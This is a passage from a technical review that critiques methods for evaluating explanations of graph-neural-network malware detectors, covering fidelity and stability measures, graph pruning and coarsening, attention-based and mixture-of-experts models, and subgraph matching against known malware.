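Shokouhinejad and colleagues then combined the two best explainers, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, in a method called RankFusion. It converts each explainer's scores to ranks, which puts them on the same scale. If an edge's two ranks are close, RankFusion keeps the higher one. If they are far apart, it uses the rank from whichever explainer was more accurate at that explanation size.

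For example, suppose a graph has 100 edges, the most important edge has rank 100, and two ranks are "close" if they differ by less than 10. An edge that one method ranks at 95 and the other at 90 gets 95. If integrated gradients is more accurate than guided backpropagation, an edge that integrated gradients ranks at 40 and guided backpropagation at 95 gets 40.

RankFusion was more accurate than either explainer at every explanation size, but its advantage over integrated gradients was modest. This is unsurprising because RankFusion follows the more accurate explainer wherever the two disagree strongly. The team also used accuracy both to choose between ranks and to judge the result. If it measured both on the same programs, the comparison is slightly biased towards RankFusion, and the team doesn't mention keeping a separate set.

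In a later overview of their research, Shokouhinejad and colleagues write that RankFusion and GEC together give explanations that are faithful and stable under perturbations. In the original study, the results they describe for RankFusion cover only accuracy and a visual comparison on one malicious program, which highlights the top 5% of edges. An analyst would have to check 1,200 edges in a graph with 24,000, about the average for one of the malware collections.

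### Does a stable score mean a stable explanation?

To test consistency, Shokouhinejad and colleagues made 20 slightly damaged copies of every graph, ten with nodes removed at random and ten with edges removed. The number removed was 1% of the total plus the logarithm of the total, rounded up. If the logarithm is natural, a graph of 9,059 nodes would lose 100 of them, or 1.1%.

They kept a copy only if the GCN gave it the same verdict and a similar embedding. As published, two embeddings count as similar if their cosine similarity is below a threshold between 0.01 and 0.03. That would select copies with almost unrelated embeddings, so the team presumably meant cosine distance (1 minus the similarity).

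They then calculated fidelity for every remaining copy and took the difference between the highest and lowest values:

$$\Delta^+ = \max_i F^+(G'_i) - \min_i F^+(G'_i)$$

Here $F^+(G'_i)$ is the Fidelity+ of copy *i*, and the same formula applies to Fidelity−. If Fidelity+ ranges from 0.50 to 0.58 across the copies of one program, Δ⁺ is 0.08. The ranges were generally narrow for Fidelity+ and somewhat wider for Fidelity−. The team concludes that the explanations are reasonably stable, particularly those from the gradient methods.

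This measure depends only on the fidelity scores, so an explainer can appear consistent even when it selects different blocks each time. If a program contains ten equivalent scrambling loops, the explainer could pick a different one in each copy and get the same fidelity every time, but an analyst who reran it would be sent to a different part of the program. An explainer that always chose useless edges could also have a Δ⁺ of zero, because its fidelity would always be close to zero.

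Removing 1% of the blocks occasionally changes the verdict, and the test excludes the copies where this happens. The exclusion is reasonable, since a different verdict should have a different explanation. But it also makes the test easier, because it removes the cases in which the explanation seems most likely to change and leaves only programs that the damage barely affected.

A direct test would compare the chosen edges. If two explanations have 50 edges each and share only 10, their overlap is 10 out of 90 distinct edges, or 11%, however similar their fidelity. Verma, Deshmukh and Dasgupta (2026) use this stricter standard in *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection*, where an explanation is stable if it stays the same when the graph's structure changes slightly. They argue that most current methods optimise only fidelity for a given explanation size. Their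 method also optimises stability, and it gave more stable explanations on MUTAG and BA-2Motif, two of the standard datasets they tested.

*Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) also compares the edges themselves, in networks that produce their own explanations. The test feeds the first explanation back into the network and measures the average difference between the old and new edge weights. On datasets where people had marked the correct explanation, the weights changed mainly on unimportant edges. If this held for malware, an analyst could trust the highest-ranked edges more than the lowest-ranked, but checking whether it does requires knowing which code matters.

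GNNExplainer can be unstable even when the graph doesn't change. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, ran it five times on each graph, with 100 rounds of optimisation per run. The rankings from different runs were often only weakly correlated. In a separate trial, the rankings did not reliably stabilise even with 1,600 rounds. The graphs were molecules, discussion threads and artificial examples, most of them much smaller than a CFG. GNNExplainer has many more edge weights to adjust in a program's graph, so its results may be even less repeatable there.

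### When the cutting changes the verdict

The main objection to fidelity is that it tests the detector on graphs unlike those it was trained on. Suppose an explanation keeps 5% of the edges in a CFG that has 24,000. Fidelity− removes the other 22,800 edges and runs the detector on the remaining 1,200, which form a graph no compiler would produce. If the verdict changes, the explanation may have missed something important, or the detector may be reacting to the unusual graph. GNNExplainer's results without GEC suggest that this problem affects malware detectors.

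Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, propose removing fewer edges. Their version of Fidelity+ removes a random 10% of the explanation's edges instead of all of them. Their version of Fidelity− keeps the explanation and removes a random 10% of the other edges. They repeat the random removal 50 times and average the results. In the CFG with 24,000 edges, the new Fidelity+ would remove about 120 edges instead of 1,200, and the new Fidelity− about 2,280 instead of 22,800.

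They tested the measures on four datasets in which a known pattern determines the correct label. Two contain artificial graphs with a pattern attached to a tree, one contains other artificial graphs, and the fourth is MUTAG, the set of molecules. Starting with the correct pattern, they removed some of its edges and added unrelated ones to create explanations of known quality. They then checked whether fidelity ranked these explanations correctly. In the table, 1 means a perfect ranking, 0 means no relation and −1 means a completely reversed ranking. (The signs for Fidelity+ and Fidelity− are adjusted so that higher is always better.)

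| Network and dataset | Fidelity+, original | Fidelity+, robust | Fidelity−, original | Fidelity−, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Tree-Cycles | −0.23 | 0.99 | −0.21 | 0.99 |
| GCN, Tree-Grid | −0.10 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| GCN, BA-2motifs | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| GCN, MUTAG | 0.19 | 1.00 | −0.28 | 1.00 |
| GIN, Tree-Cycles | −0.20 | 1.00 | −0.23 | 1.00 |
| GIN, Tree-Grid | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.99 |
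| GIN, BA-2motifs | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| GIN, MUTAG | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The original Fidelity+ tended, at least slightly, to rank worse explanations above better ones in four of the eight cases. The robust version ranked them almost perfectly in seven. In the eighth, GIN on Tree-Grid, every version of fidelity tended to score worse explanations higher. Zheng and colleagues suspect that GIN generalised poorly on that dataset. If so, it may not have relied on the known pattern, and an explanation faithful to the network would differ from the supposedly correct one.

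The repair may not work as well for malware. If a program contains many copies of the same evidence, removing 10% of one explanation might barely change the output, so good and bad explanations would both score close to zero. The robust Fidelity− leaves nine tenths of the program in place, which will often preserve the verdict whatever the explanation contains, so it no longer tests whether the explanation is enough by itself. Zheng and colleagues also acknowledge that their measures, like the originals, give a perfect score to an explanation that includes the entire graph. Comparisons therefore still have to use explanations of equal size.

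*F-Fidelity*, a follow-up by Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), identifies two further weaknesses. Some classifiers react badly even to small cuts, and removing a fixed percentage of a large explanation can still be a large cut. *F-Fidelity* therefore trains the classifier further on inputs with random parts missing, and never removes more during the test than during this training. If the limit is 10% of a graph with 10,000 edges, the test can remove at most 1,000 edges, even from an explanation with 5,000.

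F-Fidelity fine-tunes the classifier on inputs with parts removed at random. An older method retrains it on inputs without the parts an explainer chose, so the shape of the holes can reveal the class, much as a missing face in a photograph reveals that there was a person. F-Fidelity avoids this problem because its removals don't depend on any explainer. In experiments with images, time series and text, it ranked deliberately degraded explainers more accurately than earlier measures. The original fidelity measure sometimes scored completely random explanations higher than ones that matched the known answer. But F-Fidelity tests a modified classifier, and a malware analyst needs to know why the detector in use flagged a file.

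### Two ways to remove an edge

Even when a test removes only one connection, the result can depend on how it is removed. In the toy network that replaces each block's value with an average, B2's first update gave 5 / 4 = 1.25, because B2 started at 1, B3 at 4, and B1 and B4 at 0. Deleting the connection between B2 and B4 leaves only three values to average, so the result rises to 5 / 3 = 1.67. Keeping the connection but setting the message from B4 to zero leaves the average at 1.25, because B4's value was already zero. Deleting the connection makes B4 look influential only because it increases the weight of the remaining values.

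Di Mauro and colleagues prove that the two kinds of removal always give the same result in a GIN that sums its neighbours' values. The results can differ in a GCN, because it divides by the number of connections, and in networks with attention, because they rescale the weights of the remaining neighbours.

To test whether the method of removing edges matters in practice, the researchers built two versions of integrated gradients, one for each kind of removal, and tested each version with both kinds. They could analyse 11 combinations of dataset and network, which included GCNs and attention networks. In ten of them, the relative scores of the two versions depended on how the test removed edges. In nine, each version outscored the other when the test used its own kind of removal. Using probabilities instead of the network's raw scores also changed the result for some combinations.

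A high fidelity score may show that an explainer and its test define removal in the same way. Shokouhinejad and colleagues rebuilt each graph from the edges they kept, so their GCN recalculated the number of connections for every block. They didn't test silencing the messages along the removed edges instead, which might change the five explainers' scores and possibly their ranking.

### High scores for misleading explanations

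*GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that a self-explaining network can give the right verdict with an explanation unrelated to it. In these networks, one part selects a subgraph as the explanation and another classifies the program from that subgraph alone, which seems to guarantee that the explanation is faithful.

The two parts can get around this by developing a signalling code. Suppose every program has an entry block and an exit block. The selector processes the whole program, then highlights the entry block if it classifies the program as malicious and the exit block if it classifies it as harmless. The classifier only has to learn which block corresponds to which verdict. Its verdicts can be perfect, and they stay the same when it receives only the highlighted block, so the block looks like a sufficient reason. But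 both blocks appear in every program, and the explanation doesn't show which parts of the program the selector used to classify it.

Azzolin and colleagues prove that several published designs can reach the best possible accuracy in this way. They also trained three designs on four datasets to give meaningless explanations chosen in advance, such as punctuation marks in a sentiment analysis task. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the explanations matched the chosen ones with an F1 score above 92%. Accuracy usually changed little; on MUTAG, for example, one network's accuracy fell from 80.6% to 79.6%. Many existing measures of faithfulness failed to detect these misleading explanations, which can also arise unintentionally. The team proposes a measure that considers all the usual kinds of change to the rest of the graph, whereas older measures each consider only one.

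The proof doesn't apply to an ordinary GCN with a separate gradient explainer, because the GCN has no selector that could send a coded signal. The explanation can still mislead when it faithfully shows a shortcut the GCN uses, such as code that only identifies the collection a program came from.

*Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Betala and Agarwal, 2026) presents a test meant to detect shortcuts of this kind. It argues that neither fidelity nor stability shows whether an explanation has found the true cause of a label. The test trains a new network to concentrate on the parts that an explainer selected, then measures its accuracy on graphs that differ systematically from the training data. The explainer's score is the relative improvement in accuracy over ordinary training, so a rise from 60% to 66% gives a score of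 10%. The evaluation used 11,200 models trained on artificial graphs and molecules.

Malware researchers could run a similar test by training on old programs and testing on new ones. A start-up routine from an old compiler would be little help in detecting recent malware, so an explainer that selected it would get a low score. But the original detector might have relied on that routine, in which case the test would penalise the explainer for the detector's mistake.

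## Experiments with smaller graphs and with models built to explain themselves

Fidelity tests measure how well an explanation fits a given detector and its graphs. Researchers have also changed the graphs and the detectors, hoping for explanations that require less computation and are easier to read. Some shrink the graphs before training. Others build the explanation into the network, or explain new malware by finding pieces of known malware in it.

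### Deleting parts of the graph

Mohammadian, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Malware Detection through Integrated Graph Reduction and Learning Techniques*, believed they were the first to prune graphs before training a malware detector. They used angr to extract static graphs from 2,313 malicious and 520 harmless Windows programs. In total, the CFGs had 266 million blocks, and the FCGs had 139 million functions but only 15.4 million calls. A call connects at most two functions, so more than three quarters of the functions neither made nor received a recorded call. Programs probably reach some of these functions only through pointers, and others may be data that angr decoded as code.

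The team compared four ways to shrink the graphs. Leaf Prune, their own method, deletes every node with at most one connection. In the toy program's CFG, it would delete B1 and B5. B4 would then have only one connection, but it would stay because the method makes a single pass.

K-core repeats the deletion until every remaining node has at least *k* connections. With *k* = 2, it would also delete B4 and leave only the XOR loop, if the loop's two edges are counted separately. With *k* = 3, it would delete everything. Comp Prune, also new, deletes the smallest of the disconnected pieces that make up a graph. Walk index sparsification (WIS) keeps all the nodes and deletes edges, starting with those that have a poorly connected node at one end.

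| Method | Settings | Functions removed from the FCGs | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | – | none | 94.5% |
| Leaf Prune | – | more than 81% | 95.4% |
| Comp Prune | smallest 50%, 70% or 90% of pieces | at least 45%, 63% or 81% | 94.2% |
| K-core | *k* = 1, 2 or 3 | almost all at *k* = 3 | 88.9% |
| WIS | 20% or 40% of edges | none | 94.7% |

The percentages for Comp Prune follow from the number of pieces. The FCGs consisted of 126 million pieces, so deleting 90% of them removes at least 113 million functions. Mohammadian and colleagues found that Leaf Prune left even smaller graphs. It shrank the CFGs less because fewer blocks are isolated.

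Leaf Prune's gain of 0.9 points could be due to chance, since each of those two averages covers only two models, one for each kind of graph. But the detector clearly worked without most of the functions. Always answering "malicious" would score 81.6%. K-core's low average probably comes from its harsher settings. With *k* = 1, it deletes only isolated nodes, and it did about as well as Leaf Prune on the CFGs.

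Pruning can remove nodes that would help explain a verdict, and accuracy doesn't measure that loss. In the toy program's FCG, `open`, `send` and `exit` each have a single connection, to `main`. Leaf Prune deletes all three, so an explainer could only point to `main`. System functions are often leaves like these, and their names are the easiest part of a call graph for an analyst to read.

Pruning can also be based on what the code does instead of the graph's shape. *SeGDroid* (2024), an Android detector, keeps only the parts of the call graph around security-related system functions. In the toy program, such a method would presumably keep `open` and `send`. However, it depends on someone's list of sensitive functions.

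Mohammadian and colleagues then ran GNNExplainer and measured the detector's accuracy on the highest-scoring edges alone. With FCGs, whose nodes carried an encoding of each function's name, accuracy was about 92% with a tenth of the edges. With CFGs pruned by WIS, it was as low as 75%, worse than always answering "malicious". They didn't test whether removing the highest-scoring edges changed the verdict, so the 92% shows only that the selected edges were enough to reach that accuracy.

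### Merging blocks and splitting them into instructions

Coarsening shrinks a graph by merging connected nodes into super-nodes and recording which nodes went into each. In the toy CFG, merging B2 and B3 turns the loop into one super-node and the graph into a chain of four nodes. If an explainer picks that super-node, an analyst can use the record to trace it back to B2 and B3. Shokouhinejad and colleagues note in their survey that coarsening doesn't need labels on individual nodes, which malware datasets lack.

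Higgins and colleagues used coarsening because their assembly flow graph, which has one node for every instruction, is much larger than a CFG. They build it by replacing each block with a chain of its instructions. Edges into the block now go to its first instruction, and edges out of the block start from its last. The toy program grows from 5 nodes and 5 edges to 14 nodes and 14 edges. The XOR in B3 becomes a separate node, so an explainer can select it without selecting the counter.

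Coarsening a graph of this size directly would take too much computation, so the team coarsened the CFG instead, in a procedure they call Meta-Coarsening:

1. Coarsen each CFG, and describe each super-node by the sum of its instructions' encodings.
2. Train a GCN on the coarsened graphs and score their edges with integrated gradients.
3. Keep the highest-scoring edges until they cover 10% of the nodes.
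4. Trace those super-nodes back to their blocks and then to their instructions.
5. Train a second GCN on the resulting instruction graphs, with only the opcode as a feature, and explain that network in the same way.

They tried two coarsening methods. Variation Edges merges neighbouring nodes where doing so changes the graph's overall structure least. Kron reduction, which the team says isn't strictly coarsening, roughly halves the graph at each step. It preserves the effective resistance between the remaining nodes, which is the resistance you would measure between them if every edge were a resistor.

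| Coarsening | Blocks left | Accuracy, block network | Accuracy, instruction network | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90.1% | 88.7% | 89.4% |
| Variation Edges | 75% | 89.4% | 90.1% | 89.8% |
| Variation Edges | 25% | 92.3% | 86.6% | 89.4% |
| Kron | 25% | 89.4% | 90.1% | 89.8% |
| Variation Edges | 0.1% | 81.0% | 88.0% | 84.5% |
| Kron | 0.1% | 83.1% | 89.4% | 86.3% |

The scores imply a test set of 142 programs, so the best average beats the baseline by one prediction in 284. Higgins and colleagues suggest that coarsening may help a network generalise, but this difference is too small to support that. More usefully, Kron could discard three quarters of the nodes with no apparent loss of performance.

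The last two rows are more surprising because the block network was still right more than 80% of the time, compared with 55% for always answering "malicious". At that setting, a CFG of 14,000 blocks shrinks to about 14 super-nodes and loses almost all its control flow. A few groups of summed instructions are evidently enough to classify most of these programs. All the harmless programs came from one collection and all the malware from another, so the instruction mix may partly reveal which collection a program came from.

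### Why did removing the instructions change so little?

The explanations of blocks and of instructions scored very differently. Both fidelity measures here are the share of correctly classified programs whose verdict changed.

| Coarsening | Fidelity+, blocks | Fidelity+, instructions | Fidelity−, blocks | Fidelity−, instructions | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.621 | 0.046 | 0.106 | 0.031 | 0.637 |
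| Kron, 75% of blocks left | 0.675 | 0.030 | 0.083 | 0.042 | 0.713 |
| Variation Edges, 0.1% left | 0.471 | 0.216 | 0.455 | 0.301 | 0.190 |

Without coarsening, removing the selected blocks changed the verdict for roughly 80 of 128 programs. Removing the selected instructions did so for about six of 126.

Higgins and colleagues regard the low figure as good news. They argue that if the selected blocks are both necessary and sufficient for the verdict, it should be very hard to find a smaller part of them that is also both. A low score for the instructions then confirms that the blocks had already captured what matters. They turn this into a measure, λ, which subtracts the characterization score of the instructions from that of the blocks:

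$$\lambda = \mathrm{Char}_{\text{blocks}} - \mathrm{Char}_{\text{instructions}}$$

A higher λ counts as better, but the figures could also simply mean that the named instructions hardly ever mattered to the verdict. An explainer that picked useless instructions would have a Fidelity+ near zero and get the highest λ the selected blocks allowed, while one that found the one decisive XOR in those blocks would get a λ near zero. The problem shows in the last row of the table, where the instruction explanations have the highest characterization score in the study, 0.312, but a λ less than a third of the baseline's.

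Contrary to the argument, a small part can sometimes be both necessary and sufficient. If a verdict depends on block B3, and within B3 on the XOR instruction, then both are good explanations, but the instruction is the better one.

The team's reading has some merit, though. The two columns describe different networks, and the second GCN received only the tenth of the program that the first explanation had selected, so removing a tenth of its input cut around 1% of the program instead of 10%. If that input was full of evidence, plenty would remain after the cut. This would also explain the low Fidelity−, since almost any tenth of the instructions might be enough. But an analyst would then have no reason to prefer the named instructions to their neighbours. The study didn't remove random instructions for comparison, which would help to settle this.

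The assembly flow graph therefore makes it possible to name an instruction, but the experiment doesn't show that the right one was named. Higgins and colleagues also report a measure, β, which is 1 when a node's features mix several instructions and 0 when they don't. β was 1 for every block graph and 0 for every instruction graph, which the way the team built the graphs guaranteed.

Harmless programs were easier to explain than malware. Without coarsening, block explanations had a characterization score of 0.805 for harmless programs and 0.587 for malware. The GCN may have recognised some code typical of the harmless collection.

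### FCGAT: ranking functions by attention

The explainers discussed so far work on a finished detector. In *FCGAT*, Someya, Otsubo and Otsuka (2023) built a classifier that ranks functions as part of its calculation. They chose functions because analysts find them easier to interpret than bytes or basic blocks.

FCGAT uses word2vec to learn a vector of 100 numbers for each instruction, then averages the vectors over each function. It reverses the edges of the call graph so that information flows from a called function to its caller. In the toy program, `main` would receive information from `open`, `send` and `exit`. FCGAT passes this information through a single graph attention layer, to avoid diluting each function's own features.

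The readout, Set2Set, supplies the ranking. It makes four passes over the functions. In each pass *t*, a small recurrent network produces a query vector $q_t$, and every function gets a weight according to how well its embedding $u_i$ matches the query:

$$\alpha_{i,t} = \frac{\exp(u_i \cdot q_t)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j \cdot q_t)}, \qquad r_t = \sum_i \alpha_{i,t}\, u_i$$

Suppose the match $u_i \cdot q_t$ is 3 for `send`, 1 each for `main` and `open`, and 0 for `exit`. The weights are then 0.76, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.04, and the weighted average $r_t$ consists mostly of `send`. The next query depends on $r_t$. After the fourth pass, the classifier receives $q_4$ and $r_4$, and the analyst receives the functions ranked by their fourth-pass weights.

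FCGAT had a macro-F1 of 98.15% on the six MalwareBazaar families and 98.18% on the nine Microsoft families. GEMAL, an earlier call-graph classifier that the team rebuilt for comparison, did about as well, with 97.82% and 98.37%.

To study the rankings, Someya and colleagues trained FCGAT to sort 23,369 malicious programs from BODMAS into eight categories, such as ransomware and worms. It was 95.04% accurate on held-out programs. They then trained it on all the programs and classified each one using only its highest-ranked functions.

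| Functions kept | Average number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 69.67% |
| 10% | 57 | 71.73% |
| 30% | 170 | 68.57% |
| 50% | 283 | 78.20% |
| 80% | 453 | 85.96% |
| 100% | 565 | 95.06% |

The result for six functions, which Someya and colleagues call surprising, may not support their conclusion that about six functions can characterise malware, because 67.1% of the programs were Trojans. A network that labelled every small fragment a Trojan would score 67.1% whichever functions it received, only 2.6 points below the reported figure. Accuracy also barely changes as the share of functions rises from 1% to 40%, as expected if most fragments got the same label. Accuracy for each category would show whether this happened, but the published figures combine all eight categories.

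For the same reason, their comparison with CFGExplainer is misleading. With a tenth of the nodes, FCGAT kept 71.7% accuracy and CFGExplainer 52.4%, but Herath and colleagues tested CFGExplainer on 12 classes of equal size, where always choosing the same class would score 8.3%.

Only some of the functions with the highest weights are clearly related to what the malware does. In 260 of 967 downloaders, the top function was `InternetOpenW`, which opens an internet session. In two samples of the GandCrab ransomware, the top two functions were `aes_encrypt` and `aes_decrypt`. Among Trojans, however, the most common top function belonged to a packer, and the next most common came from the Visual Basic runtime. Among worms, it was `abnormal_termination`, which relates to error handling. Someya and colleagues acknowledge the packer and observe that FCGAT seems to pick out functions shared by very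 similar samples. This is useful for grouping related files, but shared code isn't necessarily harmful.

### What an attention weight can and cannot show

A high attention weight means that a function's embedding counts heavily in a weighted average. The function may still have little effect on the verdict, because the classifier may ignore most of what it contributed. Suppose `exit` has a weight of 0.9 and the embedding (0, 5), and `send` has a weight of 0.1 and the embedding (30, 0). The weighted average is (3, 4.5). If the classifier uses only the first number, the verdict depends entirely on `send`, even though `exit` ranks much higher by attention weight.

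The weights also have to add up to 1, so some function still comes first even if nothing in the program is informative. The embedding of `main` already contains information from the functions it calls, so a high weight for `main` may be due to `send`.

Someya and colleagues accept part of this objection. They don't interpret the attention on the graph's edges, because a function's only neighbour gets a weight of 1 however unimportant it is. They do trust the readout weights, but the ranking uses only those from the fourth pass, while the classifier also receives $q_4$, which depends on the three earlier passes. A function could therefore influence the verdict through the second pass without appearing in the ranking.

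Without the attention weights, the rankings for the two GandCrab samples look equally convincing. In one sample, the two encryption functions had weights of 0.598 and 0.402, which is practically all the attention. In the other, they also came first and second, but with weights of 0.033 and 0.008. The top five functions in that sample together had less than 7% of the weight, and the rest was spread over functions the analyst wouldn't see.

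The only reported test of FCGAT's weights keeps the top functions. Deleting those functions and checking whether the verdict changes would test the objection more directly, as would comparing the weights with gradient scores for the same functions.

### Stacked networks: attention over models

*Explainable Attention-Guided Stacked Graph Neural Networks for Malware Detection* applies attention weights to whole networks rather than to pieces of code. A GCN, a GIN and a graph attention network each classify the program's CFG, and a fourth network combines their predictions. It computes a weight $\alpha_i$ for each of the three from that network's predicted probabilities, multiplies the probabilities by these weights and passes the results through further layers.

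Gradient explainers still have to supply the explanation. They score every edge separately for each of the three networks. The method rescales each network's scores so that they add up to 1, and then averages them:

$$\beta_{a,k} = \sum_{i=1}^{3} \alpha_i\, \tilde{\beta}_{i,k}$$

Here $\tilde{\beta}_{i,k}$ is the rescaled score of edge *k* in network *i*. If the three networks give the edge from B2 to B3 scores of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2, and the attention weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the combined score is 0.27.

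The dataset had 512 malicious and 319 harmless programs from the same three collections as CIC-DGG-2025. The stacked model was 86.14% accurate and the best single network 83.73%, a difference of about four programs in a test set of 166. Averaging the three networks' outputs gave 82.93%, slightly below two of the individual networks, so the learned combination may have helped.

The study also imitated obfuscation by adding random edges to the test graphs. With 30% extra edges, the stacked model lost 2.1 points, while the single networks lost between 3.3 and 4.5. Adding edges at random is a mild attack, since a malware author would choose them more carefully.

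The stacked model's explanations had a lower Fidelity− than those of the single networks, and a similar Fidelity+. But the test with random edges suggests this model's verdicts are harder to change in general, so its Fidelity− might be lower for any selection of edges, even a random one.

The objection to attention applies here too. The layers after the weighting can amplify or ignore any of the three answers, so $\alpha_i$ need not match a network's influence on the verdict. The study doesn't test whether the two match, and it leaves a test with human analysts to future work.

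### Mixture of experts: weights that enter the verdict directly

*Routing-Aware Explanations for Mixture of Experts Graph Models in Malware Detection* describes a related design that partly avoids this problem. All its experts share the same message passing. In each layer, a node receives the mean, maximum and standard deviation of its neighbours' values, each calculated twice, once with equal weights and once with more weight for well-connected neighbours. Each of six experts then summarises the graph with a different one of these six statistics and gives its own malware score.

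A small network called the router chooses two experts for each program and gives them weights, or gates, that add up to 1. The final score is simply the weighted sum

$$\hat{y} = \sum_{e} \alpha_e\, o_e$$

where $o_e$ is the output of expert *e* and $\alpha_e$ is its gate. An extra penalty in training keeps the router from always choosing the same pair. Without it, one pair of experts handled most of the test programs.

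To explain a verdict, the method uses integrated gradients to score the edges for each of the two chosen experts, then weights the scores by the same gates and adds them up. This is sounder than in the stacked model because the final score is a weighted sum with no further processing. As long as the gates stay fixed, the weighted edge scores add up to the change in the final score.

The method allows rescaling each expert's scores to a common range, which discards information about how strongly the expert responded. If an expert with a gate of 0.7 raises the malware score by 0.1 and one with a gate of 0.3 raises it by 4, their contributions are 0.07 and 1.2. After rescaling, the first expert's edges would dominate the explanation even though it contributed less.

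The gates also depend on the program. If the XOR loop led the router to pick a certain expert, the explanation leaves out that effect because it starts after the choice. This kind of routing-aware explanation shows which experts the router chose, but not why.

The experiment used the same 831 programs as the stacked model.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best single network | 89.10% |
| All six experts, weighted by the router | 89.10% |
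| One expert, chosen by the router | 91.03% |
| Two experts, no balancing penalty | 91.67% |
| All six experts, equal weights | 92.31% |
| Two experts, with balancing penalty | 93.59% |

The best version classified 146 of 156 test programs correctly, compared with 139 for the best single network. Six experts with equal weights got 144 right, so most of the gain doesn't require a router. When the router weighted all six, accuracy fell back to that of the best single network.

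The version with two experts and the balancing penalty also had the best fidelity and characterization scores at every explanation size. But the comparison included only the five mixtures, so it doesn't show whether a mixture of experts is easier to explain than an ordinary GCN. The study also didn't compare the gated explanation with a plain average of the experts' edge scores, which would show whether the gates improve the explanation.

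### Android systems

Three recent Android detectors apply similar ideas to call graphs, where function names make the explanations easier to read. *A novel graph neural network-based approach for android malware detection* (Tian, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents GRED, which refines an app's FCG, describes the system functions by their meaning and position, and classifies the result with a GNN based on Top-K selection. In such networks, a layer typically scores the nodes and keeps only the *k* highest, so the remaining nodes serve as a ready-made explanation.

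Unlike attention, this kind of selection prevents a discarded node from contributing anything further. But the node may already have passed information to its neighbours, so a remaining function's influence can come from a deleted one. Tian and colleagues report better detection than existing methods on two large datasets and say that the explanations pinpoint malicious behaviour.

*Anakin* (Andresini, Appice and colleagues, 2026) takes the more conventional approach of applying GNNExplainer to a trained GNN, instead of building a model that explains itself. It extracts a graph of important system functions from each app's FCG and trains the GNN on these graphs. On 26,527 apps, *Anakin* was more accurate than neural networks that used sequences of system calls. Andresini and colleagues also use the explanations to investigate why the detector missed some malware. This is a good use for an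 explainer, because an analyst who knows that an app is malicious can check whether the explanation covers the harmful part.

*Explainable Android Malware Detection and Malicious Code Localization Using Graph Attention* (2025) returns to attention to mark the parts of a call graph that led to the verdict. It aims to locate malicious code within individual classes of an app and even smaller units. This is a more demanding goal than preserving a verdict, because the code it locates must actually be malicious.

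### SubMatch: explaining new malware by old malware

An ordinary explainer may highlight B2, B3 and B4 but doesn't connect them with anything an analyst has seen before. *Dual Explanations via Subgraph Matching for Malware Detection* (Shokouhinejad, Razavi-Far and colleagues, 2025) presents SubMatch, a method meant to make this connection. It keeps a library of explanatory subgraphs from known programs and searches for them in each new program the detector flags.

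To build the library, the team trains a GNN and runs a gradient explainer on the training programs that the GNN classified correctly. For each program, they grow one connected subgraph from the highest-scoring edges, using the GEC procedure from the consistency study. If the GNN gives the subgraph alone the same label as the whole program, they add the subgraph to the library as a "verified" malicious or benign pattern. "Verified" is too strong a word, because the only check on the pattern is the classifier whose verdict is in question.

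When the detector flags a new program, the search algorithm VF2 looks for each pattern in the program's CFG. It pairs one block of the pattern with one block of the program, extends the pairing along the edges and backtracks as soon as something doesn't fit. The search can either require the matched part to have the same edges as the pattern (isomorphism) or allow extra ones (monomorphism). Paired blocks must also have identical features in the strict setting, or embeddings with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 in the relaxed setting.

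Each block in the new program then gets a score, which goes up by 1 for every malicious pattern that includes the block. If no malicious pattern includes it, the score goes down by 1 for every benign pattern that does. A block in no pattern gets 0.

Suppose the library contains the XOR loop followed by the sending block, from two Trojans, and the opening block followed by the loop, from a backup tool.

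| Block | Malicious matches | Benign matches | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 open | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| B2 loop test | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| B3 XOR body | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| B4 send | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B5 exit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B2 and B3 keep their full scores although the backup tool contains them as well. Shokouhinejad and colleagues chose this rule as a precaution. But an analyst would want to know about the benign match, because it shows that the loop isn't unique to malware. The score also grows with the number of similar samples in the library. Twenty variants of one Trojan could give a block a score of 20, which measures how common the pattern is among the stored programs rather than how dangerous it is.

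The experiment used 115 malicious and 320 harmless programs, with a fifth of them set aside for testing. In the strict setting, the best result came from a GCN, which matched 16 of the 23 malicious test programs to something in the library. GraphSAGE matched 15 and the graph attention network 12, although GraphSAGE's matches covered more blocks on average. The remaining programs scored 0 everywhere and so got no explanation. The failure is at least visible, whereas an attention ranking always puts some function first.

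None of the malicious programs matched a benign pattern in the strict setting, which the team takes as a sign that the matches are meaningful. In the relaxed setting, some blocks matched both kinds. But the malware again came from different collections than the harmless programs, and this difference could also explain the clean separation in the strict setting.

The other concern is speed, because subgraph matching is NP-complete in general and Shokouhinejad and colleagues report no running times. Their training set of about 350 programs could supply at most about 350 patterns. The BODMAS malware in the two ensemble studies averages 63,000 blocks per CFG. In a CFG of that size, comparing one starting block from each pattern with every block takes about 22 million comparisons, before the search follows any edges. The number grows in proportion to the size of the pattern library, so a library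 built from a million programs would need about 63 billion. Requiring identical features rules out most starting points quickly, but the relaxed setting leaves many more to search.

Both settings require every edge of the pattern to be present, so a single junk block can still hide it.

SubMatch searches only programs that the detector has already flagged. Searching the harmless test programs for the malicious patterns too would take little extra work. If the patterns appeared about as often in those programs, a match would not be evidence that a program is malicious.

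## Evidence from malware analysts and from code with known behaviour

Fidelity measures which code changed a classifier's output, but an analyst wants to know whether the highlighted code does the harm and whether the highlighting makes the job easier. A faithful explanation can fail on both counts if the detector relies on a shortcut. Testing whether the highlighted code is harmful requires programs in which someone has marked the malicious functions, and testing whether the highlighting helps requires professional analysts.

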